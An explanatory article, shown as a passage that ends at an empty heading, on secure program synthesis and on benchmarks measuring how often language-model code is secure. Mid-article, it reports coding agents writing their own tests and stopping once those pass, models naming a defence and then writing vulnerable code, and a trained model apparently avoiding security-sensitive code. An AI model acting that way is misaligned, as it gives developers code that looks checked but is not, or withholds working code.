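# Secure program synthesis: getting AI models to write code with security guarantees

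## What a security guarantee for a program is

Secure program synthesis is the automatic production of a program together with a statement of what makes it secure and evidence that it meets that statement. The strongest evidence is a mathematical proof that a machine can check. Secure program synthesis combines the older fields of program synthesis, in which a tool derives code from a description of what the code must do, and formal verification, in which people prove that existing code meets such a description. It has become a practical concern because developers now routinely have large language models write code. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Veracode in which such code was nearly always well-formed but still often insecure.

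### From Church's problem to language models

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked how to get from mathematical requirements to a circuit that fulfils them. *The Church Synthesis Problem over Continuous Time* (Rabinovich and Fattal, 2024) states the problem using a logical formula φ(I, O) that relates an endless stream of inputs I to an endless stream of outputs O. The task is to find a procedure that determines whether some operator F makes φ(I, F(I)) true for every I. The requirement that the formula hold for every input stream separates synthesis from writing a plausible program and testing it. In 1969 Büchi and Landweber solved the problem for one family of logical formulas and for operators that a finite-state machine can compute.

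Later methods mostly work by search. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (von Hippel, 2025) describes the usual pattern, in which a synthesiser explores a space of possible programs and keeps narrowing it until a candidate fits the specification. A *specification* is a formula for what a program must do or must never do. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, it would require the result to be at least as large as each of them and equal to one of them. In one common design, a generator proposes a program that is correct on a small set of inputs. A *verifier*, a program that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification on every input, then either accepts the proposal or returns an input on which it fails. The generator then tries again with that input added to the set.

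The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case, so each of these tools handles only a narrow range of problems. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, infers from an example or two how to fill the rest of a column. It takes a fraction of a second, partly because its designers left repetition and either-or choices out of its pattern language.

Language models can attempt a wider range of programs than classic synthesisers, but they don't guarantee that the code meets its specification. In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues compared a classic synthesiser with four language models on short pieces of Java. The synthesiser returned only code that satisfied the specification, but it could handle little beyond basic assignments and arithmetic. All four language models solved more of the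 tasks, but each sometimes returned wrong code.

The older kind of tool did better on the problems it was built for. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave 433 specifications of finite-state controllers to ltlsynt, a search-based tool, and to OpenAI's GPT-5. ltlsynt produced solutions for 396. GPT-5 solved 229, with one attempt at each and the better of two output formats. OpenAI has since surpassed GPT-5, so that score will be out of date, but the study's findings about the failures are more durable. Another 40 of GPT-5's answers were well-formed machines that violated their specifications, and it took a verifier to tell them from the correct ones.

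### A program, a specification and a proof

In March 2026 Max von Hippel, Quinn Dougherty and two co-authors, who work on formal methods, set out secure program synthesis as the task of producing three things at once. The first is a program, S. Next comes a specification, φ, which spells out what counts as secure behaviour for that program. The last is a proof, P, that the program meets the specification. In symbols:

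P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

The double turnstile ⊨ means "satisfies". S ⊨ φ is a claim about everything S could ever do, and it is true or false whether or not anyone knows which. The single turnstile ⊢ means "proves". The proof P is a finite text, and a program can check that each step follows from the ones before.

For example, suppose a website keeps its public documents in one folder, and a function receives a file name from a visitor, joins it to the folder's location, opens the file and returns the contents. File systems treat a segment of two dots as "the folder above", so a visitor who puts such segments into the name can read files outside the public folder that the owner never meant to publish. This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. It is called path traversal and is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public catalogue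 of types of software flaw.

Here S is the function's code. The property φ is that the resolved path stays inside the allowed folder, where the resolved path is the location left after the system has worked out all two-dot segments and all symbolic links (entries on the disk that redirect to somewhere else). Written out, with n for the name, d for the state of the disk and p for a path:

for all n, d, p: if S, given n and d, opens p, then resolve(p, d) lies inside the folder

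Verification tools usually take this in the form {precondition} S {postcondition}, known as a Hoare triple. The precondition is what is assumed to hold when the function starts, in this case that the folder exists. The postcondition is what must hold when the function returns, here that any file it opened lay inside the folder.

A function that refuses every request satisfies φ. Egolf and colleagues ran into a similar problem in practice, and had to set their verifier to reject machines that met the formulas trivially by getting stuck. A usable specification for the file server therefore needs a second clause, requiring that a request for an existing file in the folder returns that file's contents. This clause is about usefulness, so adding it moves the specification some way from pure security towards a description of the whole function.

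### Five grades of assurance

Few programs come with a proof. Developers also rely on several weaker kinds of evidence, which can be ranked by how much of a program's behaviour each covers.

The weakest security guarantee is a lower average flaw rate. A benchmark may show that one model writes path traversal vulnerabilities into fewer of its file-serving functions than another model does. That is a good reason to prefer the first model, but an average over many programs doesn't establish whether the one function the website runs is flawed.

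A clean report from a *static analyser*, a tool that looks for flaws by reading code without running it, at least concerns the program in question, but it establishes only that none of the tool's patterns matched. For the file server, a widely used analyser such as CodeQL would typically trace the visitor's text from the request to the call that opens the file, and raise an alert if it found no safeguard it recognised on the way. Suppose the programmer checks that the path begins with the same letters as the folder's location. A path into a neighbouring folder whose name starts with those letters and then continues would pass the check, yet an analyser that counts any such comparison as a safeguard would report nothing. An analyser may also raise a false alarm when the programmer has written a sound check that it doesn't recognise.

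Attack tests run the function on hostile names and check what it returns. The case for ranking them above the analyser is that they show how the function behaves, such as whether it refuses a name full of two-dot segments, and not merely how its code looks. That ranking is arguable, since an analyser considers routes through the code that no test happens to take. Test results cover only the inputs tried, on the disk where the tests ran. If no test includes a symbolic link, the suite doesn't show whether the function handles symbolic links safely. Generating millions of random names covers more inputs, but still not all of them.

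The next grade is different in kind because it covers all inputs. Some programming languages exclude a whole class of flaw. Outside code marked as unsafe, the Rust compiler rejects any program that might use memory after releasing it. Whoever writes the code gets this guarantee without writing a proof. But the language's designers chose in advance to guarantee memory safety, so a file server with a path traversal flaw still compiles without a warning.

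A machine-checked proof lets the developer choose the property. Tools such as Dafny, Verus and Lean support such proofs. For the file server, the proof would cover every name and every arrangement of the disk, including symbolic links and similarly named neighbours. It would not cover anything that the formula and its model of the world leave out. The formula above assumes a single disk state d for the whole call, but on a real machine another process could replace a file with a link after the function checks the path and before it opens the file. The proof would remain valid, but a visitor who could cause such a swap could still reach files outside the folder.

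Formal work can find many bugs and still fall short of this grade. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case from September 2026 in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had the model Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into Lean, which produced 16 sets of bug fixes. They count this as excellent bug-finding but add that it does not settle whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the distinction, but it follows directly from the triple because P is always a proof about some particular φ.

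### Why no single formula will do

No single φ can define "secure" for every program, because the definition depends on what the owner wants, and no formula can recover that from the code alone. In the file server, for example, leaving the folder is a flaw. If the same code is part of a backup tool that an administrator runs over the whole disk, leaving the folder is the purpose of the program.

Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, bases a theory of exploits on this point. Every program is an attempt to emulate an intended machine, which usually nobody has written down, and a flaw cannot be defined without that machine. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, each a 32-bit number, and gives out a secret in return for its password. Informally, the security property is that one needs to know or guess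 the password. The precise version is a game in which the attacker interacts with the server for as many steps as they like, before and after a defender deposits a random pair. The chance that the server ever gives out the defender's secret must be no more than the number of steps divided by 2³². This formula refers to steps, deposits and secrets, so it is useless for a file server. Von Hippel, Dougherty and their co-authors conclude more generally that φ is always about the observable behaviour of one program, and for this reason they are sceptical of plans to collect a library of reusable security properties.

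A second limit applies even once φ is settled. Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. In the folder example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever opens a file outside the folder. Take any program A that touches no files, and write a new program that runs A and then opens a forbidden file. The new program breaks the rule exactly when A finishes, so the checker would also tell us whether an arbitrary program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can. Every fully automatic checker must therefore miss some flaws, raise some false alarms, or sometimes fail to reach a verdict.

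The theorem limits what one method can do for all programs, but a website needs a proof about only one function. If the function resolves the path, compares it with the allowed folder segment by segment, and opens a file only if the comparison succeeds, then a short argument by cases covers every input, assuming the disk doesn't change while the function runs. Finding such an argument can take ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical. Synthesis has a further advantage over verification because the synthesiser chooses S. It can pick a program that is easy to prove satisfies φ and avoid programs whose safety depends on an open question in mathematics.

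### Is security different from correctness?

If the owner's intentions define φ, "secure" may mean nothing more than "does what it should", and Von Hippel and Dougherty think this is so. They argue that attackers combine behaviours that each look like harmless oddities, so no incorrect behaviour is safe to ignore. Suppose the file server never opens a file outside the folder, but its error message depends on whether the requested file exists. The server satisfies φ, but a visitor who makes enough requests can learn which files are on the disk. *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018), by the security firm Trail of Bits, had put a similar view in terms of contracts, arguing that code that allows more changes of state than its author intended gives attackers behaviour they can use to build an attack.

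Von Hippel's dissertation makes the idea precise by defining the correctness specification as the negation of the attacker's goal. Its best evidence comes from SCTP, a protocol for moving data between computers. An earlier version of the standard did not specify which identifying tag belongs in an abort message, and some implementations chose one that let an outsider shut down a connection between two other machines. Before the attack came to light, nobody would have considered the omission a security problem. Von Hippel then found two more ambiguities in the current text and showed that misreading either one would open the protocol to attack, which the standard's lead author confirmed. Neither Linux nor FreeBSD had misread the first one.

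Current practice instead proves selected properties. In the largest recent effort, described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Proving full correctness would have required someone to first write down what each library is for. Von Hippel concedes that being sure a protocol withstands all attacks would require a complete specification of correct behaviour, broken into many small properties, plus an argument that the simplified model matches the real protocol. The dissertation checks ten properties of SCTP, which was enough to show that, within the model, the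 official repair stops an outsider who cannot read the traffic. Attackers who controlled the connection or one of its ends could still violate some of the ten properties.

Dullien provides a theoretical basis for the selective approach. In Dullien's account, not every malfunction has security implications, and security properties are a chosen part of the specification, the part that an attacker wants to violate. The disagreement with von Hippel and Dougherty is therefore about whether anyone can tell in advance which malfunctions are harmless. Dullien wrote a password server twice, once with a plain array in memory and once with linked lists, and gave the attacker the power to flip one bit of memory, once. The array version is provably safe against this attacker, which counts against the claim that every unintended state is dangerous. The same attacker can exploit the linked-list version,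 although it was built for the same intended machine. So some malfunctions are harmless, but identifying one took a proof about the particular program, and a developer who has proved only the folder property has no such proof about the error messages.

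## Measuring how often generated code is secure

A lower average flaw rate is the weakest grade of assurance, but it is the only one most generated code has. It is also how researchers judge nearly every attempt to make a model write safer code. They measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic marking. The benchmark's design matters because the same model can score more than twice as high on one benchmark as on another.

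### How a benchmark is built

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui et al., 2025) contains 119 small tasks that cover 31 types of security flaw in five programming languages. In one task, the model must write a function that takes a web address and a domain name. The function returns the address if it lies within the domain, so that the website can send the visitor there, and otherwise returns the domain's home page. The prompt gives the function's inputs and outputs, a short description and two examples. It mentions that the address comes from a user, but not that a user might abuse it. Peng and colleagues deliberately left out every such hint, because a developer who isn't thinking about security won't supply one.

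Two sets of tests then check the answer. The functional tests pass in ordinary addresses and compare the result with the expected one. The security tests pass in look-alikes, such as an address on a stranger's domain whose name ends in the same letters, and check that the function falls back to the home page. A function that compares only the last letters passes all the functional tests and fails the security tests. Peng and colleagues wrote a faulty version of this sort for each task, which shows that the security tests catch insecure code that the functional tests miss. They also wrote a sound version, which shows that a secure solution exists.

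A function's return value doesn't reveal every flaw, so CWEval also sets a time limit for tasks where an attacker might stall the program. It runs C code with a memory checker because a C program can read or write memory that doesn't belong to it.

Many older benchmarks check code with a static analyser instead of security tests. This takes less work, because nobody has to write attacks for each task, but the results are unreliable. Peng and colleagues tried the CodeQL rule for the web-address flaw on five versions of the function. It caught two insecure versions, missed two others and wrongly flagged a secure one. One of the missed versions differed from a caught one mainly in storing the domain name in a variable. They also re-ran the analyser from CyberSecEval, a widely used Meta benchmark, on the 1,916 samples that the benchmark lists as vulnerable. It flagged only 562 of them again,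 because many were fragments that it could not process properly.

*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a successful attack proves a program vulnerable, so attack tests err mainly by missing flaws. The share of programs that pass is therefore an upper limit on the share that are secure, whereas an analyser's pass rate can be too high or too low.

Some flaws can't be detected from the return value or a simple check afterwards. For example, two versions of the file server might both return nothing when asked for a file outside the public folder, one because it rejected the path and the other because it tried to open the file and happened to fail. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to tell such cases apart. The judge, GPT-5 nano, receives the code, the attack, a record of which lines ran and a statement of what the attack must not achieve.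 It agreed well with human labels (an F1 score of 0.895, where 1 is perfect), and two larger models did about equally well. It mislabelled secure code as insecure more often than the reverse. Agreement was lowest for code injection and database command injection, but the hand-labelled set had only five or six cases of each.

### The joint pass rate

The *joint pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the generated code passes both the functional and the security tests. Researchers can't work it out from separate functional and security scores, as a pair of invented models shows. Each attempts the same 100 tasks:

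| | Works | Is secure | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 55 |

Model A scores higher than Model B on both separate measures. But 30 of its working programs are insecure and 30 of its secure programs don't work, so only 40 are usable, compared with 55 from Model B. From Model A's two 70% scores alone, a reader could conclude only that its joint pass rate is between 40% and 70%.

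For years, most benchmarks tested whether code worked separately from whether it was secure. Patir and colleagues compare 13 earlier benchmarks and find that only five fully pair functional and security tests on the same task, while a sixth, SeCodePLT, does so partially. This separation has misled people. On separate benchmarks, a training method called SafeCoder had seemed to make Meta's CodeLlama much more secure without making its code less functional. Using CWEval, Peng and colleagues found that SafeCoder cut the share of answers that worked from 31% to 15%, and the share that were both working and secure from 14% to 7%. They suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive code rather than write it safely.

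Models pick their words partly at random, so one attempt per task gives a noisy score. Researchers often draw n answers to each task, count the c answers that pass, and estimate the chance that at least one answer out of k would pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers that all fail, so the fraction is the share of selections in which every answer fails. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. In the joint version, which papers call func-sec@k, secure-pass@k or sec_pass@k, c counts only the answers that pass both sets of tests.

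If three of a task's ten answers pass, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1. For k = 5, there are 252 possible selections, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Over many repetitions, the formula is right on average. Treating 30% as the true chance of success and computing 1 − 0.7⁵ gives only 0.83, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

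A high score at a large k means less for security than for function. A developer with functional tests can generate fifty programs and keep one that works, but few developers have tests that would identify a secure one. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a joint pass rate of 45% on CWEval with one answer per task and 68% with fifty. The score at k = 1 applies when a developer accepts the first answer, while scores at larger k show how much a good method of selecting answers could improve the result.

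### Scores from benchmarks that run the code

CWEval (Peng et al.) tests models on single functions with simple functional requirements. GPT-4o, the best model tested, wrote working code 81% of the time and code that was both working and secure 50% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 78% and 47%. Both models date from 2024. Allowing ten answers per task raised all the scores, but the gap between the two measures stayed at around 30 points.

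In BaxBench, the model has to write a whole backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server and answers requests. Vero and colleagues devised 28 applications, such as a forum and a shopping cart, and asked for each in 14 frameworks across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks. Security experts wrote attacks for each application and refined them against both generated and human-written solutions. Most attacks go through the interface available to outsiders. Others examine what the application leaves behind, for instance whether it stored passwords in a form that is easy to crack. The best of 11 models in early 2025 was OpenAI's o3-mini, with 61% of its backends working and 37% both working and surviving every attack. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62% and 31%. On average across the models, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

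Patir and colleagues give the model even less information. Each of their 307 tasks is a plain English description, without starter code or a function signature. They use the same description for Python, C++ and JavaScript. The strongest model they ran without an agent was GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. Of its Python programs, 39% passed all functional tests, 35% passed all security tests and 15% passed both. The share that passed both was about 8% in each of the other two languages. For the newer Claude Opus 4.7, 10% of the Python programs passed both.

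The Python figures for GPT-5 also show that, on this benchmark, knowing that a program works is barely any evidence that it is secure. If function and security were independent, the expected joint pass rate would be 38.6% × 34.5%, or 13.3%. The actual rate was 14.8%.

Developers increasingly use models through coding agents, which can run and revise the code they write. Patir and colleagues tested three. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, had the highest joint pass rate in the study, at 24% in Python. OpenHands, an open-source agent, reached only 10% with the same model. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 5%, about half the rate of Opus alone. OpenHands spent more than half of its actions on steps such as listing folders and searching for project instructions, even though its workspace was empty. The agents also wrote their own tests and stopped once those passed, so partial defences that passed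 the tests stayed in the code. Patir and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that start from nothing, since an existing project would give an agent much more to check its work against. They also compare Codex with GPT-5, which is older than the model Codex ran, so some of its lead may come from the model rather than the agent.

### Whether stronger models write safer code

The clearest comparison across model generations is a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, reported in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026). Kabanov gave 200 tasks to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, which researchers had also run on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. The others came from SusVibes, which has models write code in real open-source projects at places where a vulnerability once occurred. The new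 models solved 83% to 95% of tasks correctly, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the new models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose.

Those last two numbers are ambiguous. Lagonsin gives them as a share of all answers, but also writes that two-thirds to three-quarters of the *working* answers contained the flaw, which fits only if 24% to 36% is the secure share of working code. In that case, the joint pass rate could be as low as 20%. The CyberSecEval part also deserves less weight than the SusVibes part if Kabanov kept the original analyser, because it seldom reproduced its own verdicts for Peng and colleagues. Neither correction would change the broad result. Checkmarx, which funded the study, sells application security and so has an interest in findings that generated code is insecure, but it states that it did not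 design the tests or influence the conclusions.

Kabanov found that the models could often name the right defence when asked directly. In several cases, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote a vulnerable program anyway. Patir and colleagues audited ten failures in the handling of untrusted input, and nine contained a guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden words, that didn't stop the attack. Missing knowledge can't explain such failures, because the models identified the need for a defence but didn't implement one that worked.

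Bigger models are at most modestly better at writing secure code. On CWEval, when allowed ten answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced working code about equally often, but GPT-4o scored five points higher on code that was also secure. With one answer per task, however, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did slightly worse than the 70-billion-parameter version. Patir and colleagues found that security levels off well before the largest sizes. Evidence conflicts on whether models write more secure code when they reason through a problem before answering. Veracode found that reasoning models passed 56% of its security checks and other models 51%, but the two groups may have differed in other ways that explain the gap. In Kabanov's study, asking a model to reason harder left security unchanged and halved the number of working solutions.

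Benchmarks that leave security out of the prompt may underrate models that would write more secure code if asked. Peng and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to write secure code. With one answer per task, the joint pass rate rose by about four points for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but fell by nearly three for Llama 3.1 70B because fewer of its programs worked. In Kabanov's study, which used models two years newer, a similar reminder added between one and eight points on the tasks set in real projects. Leaving security out of the prompt therefore explains a small part of the gap.

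### The Veracode series

The most quoted figures come from Veracode, which has published new results every few months since July 2025. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four flaw types and four programming languages. Each task gives the model a function with part of its body missing and a comment that describes what the missing part should do. The model fills the gap, and Veracode's static analyser checks the result. Veracode doesn't test whether the code does what the comment describes, but it checked a small sample by hand and found that code which was secure only because it did nothing useful was extremely rare.

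The average hardly moved for a year. It was 55% in the first report, about 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% in the summer of 2026, when GPT-5.5 led with 68%. In late October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain, to an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%.

Veracode calls 73% a record and puts the previous high at 68%. But a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, so the best score has risen by only one point, which is less than one task out of 80. If we treat the tasks as independent draws, a score of 73% has a standard error of about five points, so a gap of a few points between neighbours on the leaderboard is weak evidence that one model writes more secure code than the other.

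The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that Veracode tested 11 models in the summer and 18 in October, so some of the gain may come from a different line-up. The results by type of flaw are very uneven:

| Type of flaw | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (user text becomes part of a database command) | 83% | 83.7% |
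| Cross-site scripting (user text runs as code in a web page) | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (user text forges entries in a log file) | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk could not reconcile this breakdown with the headline, because the four October figures average only 50.4%. The summer report has a similar gap, with its four categories averaging 49% and the 11 models on its leaderboard averaging 56%. This is probably because the headline covers only the newest models, while the breakdown pools the more than a hundred models tested since the series began. If so, the table shows little of the recent change. With a hundred older models in the pool, the 18 new ones would have to score around 30% on cross-site scripting to lift the pooled figure from 15% to 18%. They would still score below 15% on log injection.

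Veracode's explanation for the split is that a model can avoid SQL injection by always using the same safe construction, whatever the data. To prevent log injection, it has to identify which values come from a user, and that can depend on code far from the function it is writing. Veracode concludes that the weakness is architectural and that more training data won't fix it. Its test can't support that conclusion, because the model receives only one function, so the information it supposedly can't use isn't in the prompt. The 12% measures how often models clean up a value before logging it when they can't tell whether it is dangerous. The low score matters because a cautious programmer would clean up the value anyway, but it is little evidence of what a model could work out given the whole application.

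Veracode sells the kind of scanner that it uses to check the generated code. Vonk reports that in its October post, Veracode concludes that a mid-priced model with its scanner beats a top model without any checking. This commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the company publishes results that favour some models over others with no obvious benefit to itself. But it chose the four flaw types partly because its own analyser handles them well, and the choice of flaws largely determines the average. The summer figure would have been about 85% with only the first two types in the table, and 14% with only the last two.

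### Why the rates differ so much

Differences in the models tested explain some of the spread between benchmarks, but not most of it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear in both CWEval and BaxBench. The last column below is the joint pass rate divided by the share of working code. All figures are for one answer per task, and the DualGauge figures are for Python.

| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
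|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Peng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 81% | 50% | 62% |
| BaxBench, Vero and colleagues | GPT-4o | 45% | 22% | 49% |
| CWEval, Peng and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 47% | 60% |
| BaxBench, Vero and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 34% | 61% |
| DualGauge, Patir and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 31% | 9% | 28% |
| DualGauge, Patir and colleagues | GPT-5 | 39% | 15% | 38% |
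| DualGauge, Patir and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 47% | 24% | 52% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the entire drop from 47% to 34% comes from lower functional correctness. A backend is harder to get working than a single function, but the model's working backends were about as likely to be secure as its working functions. GPT-4o's backends were less likely to work and, when they did, less likely to be secure. A low joint pass rate can therefore reflect hard or vague tasks as much as insecure coding, so it helps to read it alongside the functional score.

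Vague task descriptions are a major cause of failure in DualGauge. Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures and found that in 14 the program computed the right thing but delivered it in the wrong form, such as a command-line tool where the tests expected a web service. The task descriptions don't specify the form, so a model has to guess. People do write vague requests, but a developer would notice the mismatch at once and ask for a correction. The 15% for GPT-5 therefore understates how often a developer would get working, secure code after a few corrections.

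Requiring code to pass every security test for a task lowers the rate further. GPT-5 passed 73% of DualGauge's individual security tests in Python, but it passed all the tests for a task only 35% of the time. This is roughly what chance alone would produce, since a program with a 73% chance of passing each of three unrelated tests would pass all three 39% of the time. The same code will therefore score lower on a benchmark with more attacks per task. BaxBench tries attacks for an average of 3.3 types of flaw per application, while CWEval and Veracode build each task around one. All-or-nothing marking is right for security because an attacker needs only one way in, but a joint pass rate is meaningful only in relation to its set of tests, so it is safe to compare models only when they were given the same tests.

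Each of these benchmarks consists of tasks where a mistake would create a vulnerability. Most everyday code isn't like that, so a joint pass rate of 24% doesn't imply that 76% of the code in an AI-written application is faulty. Estimating the number of flaws in real software from a benchmark would require knowing how often such tasks come up and how many mistakes people catch before release.

Patir and colleagues cite three studies of programmers, including one from 2023 by Perry and colleagues at Stanford, as evidence that developers may accept insecure suggestions from AI assistants and remain confident that the code is safe. The assistants in those studies are now several generations old. Whether developers catch insecure suggestions affects more code today, since Veracode estimates that AI writes about half of the committed code in teams that have adopted it.

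After reading Veracode's October results, Vonk searched his own website, built with Claude Code, for the two types of flaw on which models had done poorly. The search page inserted text safely everywhere except in one place, where, according to a comment, an outside library had already made the text harmless. Vonk's review turned up this assumption, but none of Veracode's tests would catch an error in it. He also satisfied himself that the sign-up form was safe from log injection, but he had to trace a visitor's address through every step of the program by hand.

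## Prompting and constraining a model while it writes

Developers can make a model's code safer before checking it and without retraining the model. They can change the prompt, restrict the text that the model may output, or choose a language and libraries that make some mistakes impossible. A better prompt only lowers the rate of flaws. A restriction or a safe language can guarantee the property it was built to enforce, but that property is usually much narrower than security.

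### Security instructions and optimised prompts

A general instruction to write secure code raised the joint pass rate on CWEval by only about four points, even for the models it helped. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) told leading models to write secure production code and listed the weaknesses to avoid, but 23% of the programs still contained a flaw. About 13% of the programs were flawed yet passed their functional tests, so an ordinary test suite would not have caught them. The researchers chose tasks that tend to produce flaws, so these rates are too high for everyday coding. In 203 real tasks that developers gave to coding agents, the agents introduced a new flaw in 22, or 11%.

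SecureForge automates the search for a better prompt. It first looks for harmless requests on which a particular model fails. A language model takes examples from the CWE catalogue, covering 25 of the most important types of flaw, and turns them into realistic programming tasks that don't mention attacks or weaknesses. A task might be to build a web application that looks up users' details. The model under test attempts each task, the static analyser Semgrep checks the code, and SecureForge keeps the tasks that led to flagged code.

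It then expands this small set by having a language model repeatedly rewrite each task into a different one that needs the same libraries and skills. The tested model attempts the new task several times, which gives an estimate of p_fail, the chance that Semgrep flags the result. SecureForge moves from the current task to the new one with probability

min(1, p_fail(new) / p_fail(current))

It therefore always accepts a new task that the model fails more often than the current one, and accepts a task that the model fails half as often only half the time. Each task is a rewrite of the previous one, so the chain can move far from the original task while staying mostly among tasks that the model gets wrong. This method was up to twice as successful at finding new failures as repeatedly rephrasing the original task. The final collection had 80,000 prompts.

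The last stage searches for a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. An optimiser called GEPA starts with a generic prompt and runs the model on the collected tasks. GEPA then passes the code, the types of flaw and their line numbers to GPT-5.4, which proposes a revised prompt. It keeps the most successful versions and revises them again. The search costs about $150 per model and needs no access to the model's internals.

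On new tasks, the optimised prompts cut the rate of flagged programs by up to 48%, while the share that passed the functional tests barely changed. The prompts did not reduce code injection or missing authentication. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication depends on design decisions that a single file can't capture.

The prompts also helped on the 203 real tasks, which were not used in the search. The share of programs that passed their tests and had no flagged flaw rose by up to 13.5%. The tasks came from real conversations but did not test real agent work, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had condensed each conversation into a single request that the models answered in one go. All the tasks were in Python, and a prompt tuned for one model may not work for another.

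A more serious weakness is that Semgrep both guided the search and judged the result. A prompt that led the model to avoid Semgrep's patterns without removing the underlying flaws would have scored just as well. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, retested 66 techniques, and found that the security techniques reduced analyser warnings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. Running the optimised prompts on a benchmark with real attacks, such as BaxBench, would show how much of the 48% is a real improvement.

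### Changing the odds of the next token

A language model writes one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything written so far. A decoding procedure picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose the three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first would start a call to a dangerous function. *Constrained decoding* sets the first token's probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4, so the model can't write that token at this point, regardless of the prompt. A softer method might reduce the first token's probability to 0.1, which makes the dangerous call less likely but still possible.

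Steering makes secure code more likely, without guaranteeing it, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They used the pairs to find the parts of the network most closely related to code safety, then adjusted the activity of those parts to favor safe and correct code. Across five types of flaw, this reduced the vulnerability rate by 26.9% on average and improved functional correctness by 7.5%. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar method that adds almost no running time but often reduces the share of code that works.

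### Required and forbidden phrases

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to put hard security constraints on a model's output. It also introduced the CodeGuard+ benchmark, which has 91 tasks. For each task, a person lists phrases that the program must or must not contain. If the task is to read an array at a position chosen by the user, the required phrase is a check that the position is at least zero and less than the array's size. For 42 of the tasks, the program must use a safe library function, such as C's `snprintf`, which limits how much text it writes, instead of `sprintf`, which doesn't.

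The decoder works on several partial programs at once. At each step, it extends them with tokens that the model considers likely, avoiding any that could lead to a forbidden phrase. It also makes versions with the next token of a required phrase forced in. It then keeps candidates at different stages of completing the required phrases, because otherwise it might discard the forced versions for more natural-looking ones before the phrases were complete.

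With these constraints, the joint pass rate of CodeLlama 34B rose from 49% to 61%, compared with 47% for GPT-4 without constraints. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, because whoever wrote CodeLlama's constraints knew which flaw each task was meant to provoke. The share of CodeLlama's programs that worked fell from 82% to 70%. The decoder did not always include the required phrases, so Fu and colleagues generated up to 100 programs per task to get ten that complied.

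A compliant program is certain only to contain the required phrases and none of the forbidden ones, so *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) is too generous in describing this approach as "secure-by-construction". A program that checks the position after reading the array would comply and still be vulnerable. Fu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried a second decoder that produces all the tokens together. They note that the order of a pointer check and the pointer's use matters greatly for security, whereas a keyword can often go anywhere in an English sentence. CodeGuard+ therefore lowers the rate of flaws but doesn't guarantee their absence.

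### Enforcing a language's type rules

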